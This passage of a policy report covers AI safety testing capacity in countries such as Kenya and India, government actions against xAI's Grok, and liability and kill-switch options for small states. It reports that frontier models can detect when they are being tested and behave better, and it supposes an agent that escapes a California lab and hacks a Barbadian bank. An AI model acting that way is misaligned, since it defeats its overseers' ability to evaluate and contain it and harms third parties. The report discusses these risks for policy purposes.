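| Led and ran models | Singapore and the United Kingdom (all three exercises); Japan and the United States (one each) | All four |
| Ran models but never led | Australia (two exercises); the European Union, France and South Korea (one each) | All except the European Union |
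| No record of running models | Canada and Kenya | Kenya, in one exercise |

Kenya's role grew between its two exercises. In the first, Kenyan staff graded Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis. In the second, they also built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, adding crimes that Kenyans worry about to an international test. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules. The Kenyan institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but public records list no dedicated computing power.

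Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in a test isn't the same as being able to run one. Among the twelve African projects, teams that designed a test without controlling the computing power and model access never achieved more than partial independence. They acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to repeat a test as part of independence. Canada didn't run any models either, so poverty alone doesn't explain Kenya's position. Both countries may have agreed to specialise in languages.

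Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to tests of this size. Two of the twelve projects achieved high independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of processor time, and a South African university team used paid cloud services and its own computers, without dedicated funding. If Singapore let Kenya run its own ten tasks next time, the extra cost would be small and Kenyan staff would learn to run them without help. Testing agents costs more than testing chatbots, though, because an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one task.

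### India, ASEAN and the new networks

India's AI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, links universities and research centres instead of concentrating staff in one laboratory. The government's 2024 plan for its five-year AI mission set aside about 205 million rupees (roughly $2.4 million), or 0.2% of the total, for safe and trusted AI. That would pay for about a thousand tests like Malawi's, but not for a laboratory that could test frontier models for dangerous abilities.

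India doesn't belong to the international network, which tested models in Telugu and Hindi without an Indian institute. India's absence is odd because Indian speakers are best placed to notice when an automated grader misreads Telugu. Abhishek Singh, who leads India's AI mission, said in New Delhi that identifying risks was not enough and that India lacked specific tests for its languages.

Malaysia established the ASEAN AI Safety Network when it chaired the association in 2025. Its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, named online fraud, scams and deepfakes as immediate risks, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He wanted the network to keep the work going when governments change, and countries to build the means to enforce standards so that they are not just "strong on paper". Singapore, also an ASEAN member, has led all three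 international exercises, and its testing software is open source. Laos could therefore begin with working tools, though it would still need Lao speakers to write the test questions.

Research organisations, not governments, run the Global South AI Safety Research Network, which its founders call the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. They launched it at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The five founders include Aneja's organisation, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and ITS Rio in Brazil. Aneja announced five projects for the following year:

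- tests of AI in several languages
- a classification of harms to women, for use in incident reports
- guidance for public buyers
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- evaluations of health information systems

She argued that many countries won't have their own safety institutes soon and that civil society groups see failures that a laboratory test would miss. They can also publish criticism that a ministry might prefer to keep quiet. But they can't force a vendor to provide a test account, so they will often need a government partner.

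Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras pointed out at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once, and asked them to coordinate. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* reports that India and Kenya had by then also nominated centres for the UN-supported network on capacity building. The networks could divide the work by language, since a good set of Swahili medical questions would serve Kenya, Tanzania and eastern DR Congo. If each network wrote its own set, the same few Swahili-speaking doctors would have to repeat the work for each one.

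### What should safety testing cover?

Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, wants a broad definition of AI safety that includes bias, misinformation and environmental harm. The argument for using that definition in testing is that if governments like Kenya's don't test for these harms locally, nobody else will. Britain and the United States have institutes that test whether frontier models could help with biological weapons, but neither country has much reason to check a chatbot's maternity advice in Chichewa. An additional tester would add little to what those institutes know about biological weapons, but could prevent deaths within months by being the first to test a chatbot in Chichewa.

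The Panel's November brief partly supports this. Xinhua reports the Panel's view that countries can "sidestep many AI risks" by building AI for specific tasks or adapting open-weight models. Countries can avoid a mistranslated dose this way, but not an agent that escapes from a laboratory in California, since Malawi would be exposed to that agent even if the country used no AI. The Panel warned in September that a local failure could spread across borders, and its November brief also calls for effective safeguards on frontier models before and during their use.

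Critics of a broad definition of AI safety worry that governments will run only the easy tests and count them as safety work. A ministry could publish ten reports on chatbots as its contribution and never ask what OpenAI does with unreleased agents. That would leave the most dangerous risks mainly to the developers, who already choose most of the test data that governments see.

Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so they couldn't take over this work soon, according to the Panel's preliminary report as covered by Onmanorama (2026). The Panel also found that frontier models can detect when they are being tested, according to Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*, and they may behave better as a result. This is a serious obstacle to testing for deception, but much less of a problem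 for midwives checking whether a model understands Chichewa, because a model that doesn't understand a phrase can't hide that by behaving well.

The two kinds of testing overlap more than the dispute implies. A safeguard against helping to make a virus is only as good as it is in the language where it works worst, since someone in London can use a translation tool to type a request in Yoruba. When Nigerian testers find such a gap, they help protect people in London as well as Lagos. *ROK-FORTRESS* suggests that these gaps are now rare in the leading companies' models, but its ten languages didn't include Yoruba or Hausa. Kenya's phishing tasks also fit both kinds of testing, because they measured what an agent could do and involved a crime that Kenyans already suffer.

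A government with five testers could reasonably assign four to health, welfare and fraud. The fifth could read what developers and foreign institutes publish about dangerous abilities, and ask them which languages they tested the safeguards in.

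## Holding foreign developers to account

When local tests or complaints show that a foreign AI system is harming people, a government still has to make a company abroad fix it or pay. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised fake images. They restored access within weeks, after promises of better safeguards. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants compensation from developers and a right to cut off their models. A small state can write both into law or a contract, but it would usually need a foreign court to collect the money.

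### The tools, from a letter to a lawsuit

Regulators usually start with a formal notice, which tells a company what is wrong and demands an explanation. They issue it under whatever law they enforce, such as one on communications or data protection. Even a government with as little money as Malawi's can send a notice, but the company can answer late or vaguely unless a stronger measure is likely to follow. India had such a measure in January, when the ministry could threaten to remove platforms' protection from liability for users' posts. Indian law grants that protection only while platforms meet certain duties.

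An order to remove content is based on the laws that make the content illegal. Companies often reply that users are responsible for what they post. Agência Brasil (2026) reports that Brazilian authorities answered that legal protection from liability for other people's posts doesn't cover Grok's fake images, because users don't produce them alone.

Removing posts also can't keep up with a tool that keeps making new images. *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made over 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. X, Musk's social media platform, told Brazil that it had removed 5,300 posts, roughly half an hour's output at that rate.

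A government can block a service without the developer's help by ordering domestic internet providers to stop carrying it. In Indonesia this power rests on a 2016 law and two regulations, according to a summary by the Constitutional Court of Indonesia. Users can get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country, or challenge it in court. In July 2022 Indonesia blocked eight sites, including PayPal and the games shop Steam, for failing to register with the ministry. Individuals and civil society groups sued, and the International Commission of Jurists (ICJ, 2023) submitted a brief in the case.

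To fine a foreign developer, a government needs a statute and, in practice, assets it can seize. X refused a Brazilian Supreme Court order to suspend accounts linked to people involved in the attempted coup of January 2023, and in 2024 it tried to avoid penalties by arguing that its local and foreign companies were legally separate. As Dias describes, the court blocked X across Brazil, held companies in the same group jointly liable and took money for the fines from Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company. X complied and paid, and access returned that October. Another country could copy the court's reasoning, but it would work only where the group has money that country can seize.

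Governments can set conditions in public contracts because they are free to choose what they buy. A ministry can ask for a test account, a right to stop the service and compensation for failures. The company can refuse, raise its price or sell through a local reseller that has no control over the model. These conditions also don't cover products that people get for themselves, as Grok's users did.

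Courts can hold a developer liable under general civil law or a special statute, and can award compensation to a victim who never dealt with the developer. The developer can dispute the court's jurisdiction, the facts and the enforcement of any judgment, so liability is the slowest of the six tools.

### How Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok

Grok let people "undress" women and children in photographs by typing a short request. Indonesia's communications ministry announced an investigation on 7 January and ordered a temporary block three days later. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026) cites Article 9 of a 2020 ministerial regulation as the legal basis. The article requires online services to make sure their systems don't contain or spread prohibited material, so the ministry didn't need an AI law. Nangoy's *Indonesia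 becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok* (2026) reports that xAI had limited the image tools to paying subscribers by the time of the block. Those subscribers could still make the same pictures.

Malaysia's communications regulator gave the companies more warning. It sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical safeguards and citing section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which covers obscene content. X replied on 7 and 9 January, mainly about how users could report posts. The regulator found that these replies didn't address risks in the tool's design and operation. It was right, since a woman can report a fake image only after it has been made. Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026) reports that the regulator blocked Grok on 11 January. Bernama also reports that the rest of X stayed available and that the regulator was considering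 legal action.

On 15 January, X announced that it would stop Grok from undressing real people in countries where this was illegal, according to TRT World. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, two days after meeting X's representatives. Free Malaysia Today's *Access to Grok on X restored* (2026) reports that the regulator relied on X's explanation and "early confirmation" of new measures, and said it would keep monitoring.

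Indonesia followed by unblocking Grok on 1 February. X had promised the minister in writing to strengthen its safeguards, restrict some features, enforce its policies better and set up a procedure for incidents. The ministry said it would check these measures and block Grok again if it found violations, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

Three other large emerging economies also acted:

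| Government | Start of formal action | Strongest measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Investigation, 7 January | Block, 10 January | Conditional access from 1 February |
| Malaysia | Notice, 3 January | Block, 11 January | Access from 23 January, with monitoring |
| Philippines | Block, 16 January | The same block | Access from 21 January |
| India | Notice, 2 January | Demand for more details after an inadequate reply | X promised to comply by 11 January |
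| Brazil | Joint recommendation, 20 January | Orders with a threat of fines, 11 February | Continued investigation and monitoring |

The Philippines lifted its block on Grok after several agencies carried out a technical assessment, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026). Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) reports that Grok's developer had promised to stop using "any content manipulation".

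India got a result without imposing a block. LexisNexis' *IT Ministry orders X to ‘audit’ and cease morphed pictures of women* (2026) reports that the ministry demanded a full review of Grok's technology, procedures and governance. Nine days later, government sources said that X had accepted its mistake, and about 3,500 items had gone offline, according to LexisNexis' *X ‘accepts its mistake’, assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026).

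Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, argues that the three South-East Asian governments could act quickly because they already had the legal powers to block sites and experience using them against pornography, gambling and illegal sales. A government can also use these powers against its critics, which is a good reason to let courts review each block.

The blocks probably hastened X's changes, but Indonesia and Malaysia can't take all the credit, because regulators in Britain and California were also investigating. It's also doubtful how much X had changed. X told Brazil that by 20 January it had stopped all users worldwide from making such images of real people without consent. Reuters journalists tested Grok with photographs of themselves in mid-January and again on 27 and 28 January. Dias reports that it produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts. The tests don't show whether any special safeguards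 for Malaysia worked, but they show why regulators shouldn't rely on a company's written assurances.

### Brazil asks for proof

Brazil left Grok online and demanded evidence. It had no AI law, and the joint recommendation by the federal prosecutors (MPF), the consumer secretariat (Senacon) and the data protection authority (ANPD) draws on the constitution, the consumer code and data protection law. According to a technical note by ANPD, the agency had also repeatedly tested the platform itself.

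X replied that the Grok account was like any other user's and that xAI operated it. X's Brazilian subsidiary said it had no technical or legal means to intervene. Legal experts told Dias that this defence was weak because X builds Grok into its platform, promotes it and earns money from it.

On 11 February the authorities ordered X to prove within five working days that it had put safeguards in place. They also demanded monthly reports on the number of posts removed and accounts suspended. Idec, a Brazilian consumer group, had wanted a suspension, and compared the earlier recommendation to "sending a polite letter to a forest fire". The group's criticism was fair on speed, since the orders came six weeks after the images began to spread. But Brazil's demands were better than Malaysia's because they gave officials something to check. ANPD later scheduled monitoring of AI-made intimate images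 for June and July under a new decree.

### What Mottley asked for in Bridgetown

During an on-stage conversation with António Guterres at the Bridgetown summit, Mottley was asked whether a frontier laboratory should pay for the damage when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and whether Barbados should hold a "kill switch" to end the use of that laboratory's models in a crisis. She said yes to both, allAfrica reports, and added that the kill switch had to be "a condition of the sale".

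She was answering questions, so she didn't explain what a laboratory would owe or who could use the switch. She also said that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could limit the concentration of power. Barbados could begin with its own banks. Its central bank could tell them to buy AI services only under contracts that let them stop at once, which wouldn't require power over a company in California.

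The bank in the question is hypothetical. Barbados's financial regulators found no measurable evidence that AI posed a systemic risk, though they wanted closer monitoring (Joseph, 2026, *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds*). But one bank can lose a lot of money without endangering the whole system.

### Suing over a hacked bank

Suppose an AI agent being tested in California escapes, hacks into a bank in Barbados and causes a $4 million loss. To sue the developer, the bank would first need a court with jurisdiction. Courts in Barbados and other common-law countries can generally hear a claim against a foreign company if the damage occurred in their own country. The developer would probably argue that the trial should be held in California because its engineers and records are there. It could also ignore the case, lose by default and contest the judgment later.

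Proof would be harder because the bank's logs might show only that the attack came from a rented server. The laboratory's logs would show which agent had used it. An American statute lets parties to foreign lawsuits ask a US federal court to order evidence from a company in its district, so the bank could request those logs, though the judge could refuse.

The bank would then have to show that the laboratory had been careless. After the Hugging Face breach, a developer would struggle to argue that an escape was unforeseeable, but it might show that it had followed normal industry practice. In negligence cases, courts in the English tradition are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between parties with no prior relationship. Barbados could remove both obstacles with a statute that made developers liable for break-ins by their agents even when the developers were not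 at fault. The laboratory could still blame the bank's poor security, or a customer who had ordered the attack.

If the bank won, it would need assets to collect from. A court in Bridgetown might seize payments that local customers owed the laboratory. If the laboratory's only large customer was the government, with a contract worth $250,000 a year, collecting $4 million would take 16 years.

The bank would therefore take its judgment to California. No treaty obliges American courts to enforce it, but California law generally allows courts there to enforce foreign money judgments, so the bank could collect its compensation. A Barbadian regulator could not collect a fine this way, because the law excludes fines and taxes.

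A Californian judge could still refuse to enforce the judgment if the Barbadian court lacked jurisdiction by American standards. That is a serious risk if the laboratory has never done business in Barbados. A company that has agreed in advance to accept Barbadian courts can't easily raise this objection. Mottley could therefore connect her two demands by requiring every AI company that sells to her government to accept those courts for any claim about its agents.

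The bank might do better to sue in California from the start, where the laboratory has its assets and can't dispute jurisdiction. American courts usually leave each side to pay its own lawyers. If the case cost $1 million and had a 40% chance of recovering the bank's full $4 million loss, the bank would gain $600,000 on average. A small credit union that lost $500,000 would, with the same costs and odds, end up $800,000 worse off on average by suing, so it probably wouldn't sue.

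Barbados could spare victims much of this by requiring each developer to keep a guarantee at a local bank. At 2% a year, a $5 million guarantee would cost the developer $100,000 annually. A company with sales of $250,000 in the country might well leave rather than pay that.

### What a shut-off can stop

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so every request has to go through them. A ministry can stop using the model by closing its account, and the government can keep most other people from using it by ordering a block. A downloaded open-weight model runs on the user's own machine. The ministry can switch off its own copy without asking anyone, which gives it the power Mottley wants from sellers. But to stop everyone else, officials would have to find every copy in the country. If Indonesians had been making the fake images with a downloaded model, the government would have had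 no single service to block.

Neither kind of shut-off would have saved the bank, because the agent was running in California and would have carried on even if Barbados had cut off its own citizens' access to the model. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Britain rejected a kill switch in September for a similar reason: blocking a dangerous model at home does little if the model remains available elsewhere. This argument works well for escaped agents but poorly for a faulty medical chatbot, which stops harming local patients when they can no longer use it.

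To stop the attack on the bank, the developer would have to shut down the agent, either by choice or on orders from its home government. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Nation News, 2026) reports that American lawmakers proposed this kind of power in July. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has said that kill switches may need to be mandatory (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Jack Clark*). Neither proposal would help Barbados much unless its officials knew whom to call and could expect a quick response.

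Shutting off a service can also harm the people who rely on it. Most Indonesians could do without Grok for three weeks, but when their government blocked PayPal in 2022, people lost access to their money. The government soon unblocked the site for a few days so that they could withdraw their funds.

Suppose a model checks 1,000 customs declarations a day in Bridgetown, where officers can check only 400 by hand. A 19-day cut-off, the length of the American withdrawal of June 2026, would leave a backlog of 11,400. If the restored model could check 1,300 a day, the office would need another 38 days to catch up. A government that can't bear such a delay won't switch the model off. Barbados would need a replacement ready, perhaps a small open-weight model for simple cases, and a contract that let it turn off one faulty function while keeping the rest.

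### How much market size matters

Indonesia has about a thousand times as many people as Barbados. A company that earned $1 a year per inhabitant would lose about $285 million a year if Indonesia blocked it, and $280,000 if Barbados did. It would be worth the company's while to build a $2 million safeguard to stay in Indonesia, but if only Barbados required the safeguard, leaving the country would be cheaper.

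Once a company has built the safeguard, though, extending it to another country takes little extra work. xAI offered to modify Grok for the Philippine market, according to LexisNexis' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot*, and X's January measure applied wherever such images were illegal. A small state with a clear law against the images could therefore benefit from pressure by larger ones. Such pressure can help with features that a company can turn off by location, but not with compensation or access to its logs.

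Large countries can ask much more of foreign developers than small countries can. In August 2026, X produced a compliance plan for X and Grok under Brazil's election rules, which require such plans to include measures for each provision, measurable indicators and deadlines (X, 2026). A company would be unlikely to write one for an election in a country as small as Barbados.

Having a large market doesn't protect a country from retaliation, however. X has called Brazil one of its largest user bases, but it took complaints about Brazilian court rulings to the US trade office in 2025, according to a statement reposted by the blog eratostenesaraujo (2025). The trade office can recommend tariffs, which could hurt Brazilian exporters who have nothing to do with AI.

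Joint action would help small states, within limits. The Caribbean Community has fewer than 20 million people, about half as many as Malaysia, and more than half of them live in Haiti, where few can pay for AI. Revenue of $1 per person would still be enough to justify the $2 million safeguard, though actual revenue would be lower. The members would probably gain more from sharing lawyers, test results and a standard contract than from the size of their combined market, because none would have to negotiate alone with a company many times its size.

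Trajano wants ASEAN to agree on what it expects from AI providers, including risk assessments, safe design of image tools, quick removal of illegal content and talks with regulators before a product enters the market. She warns that separate bans can push harmful content to wherever the rules are weakest. But ASEAN works by consensus, and Indonesia and Malaysia acted within a day of each other because neither waited for the other nine members. Governments could still act that quickly if they imposed blocks separately and agreed only on the terms for restoring access. In January, X dealt with the Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia one at a time, and none of the three is known to have made it publish proof that the safeguards worked.
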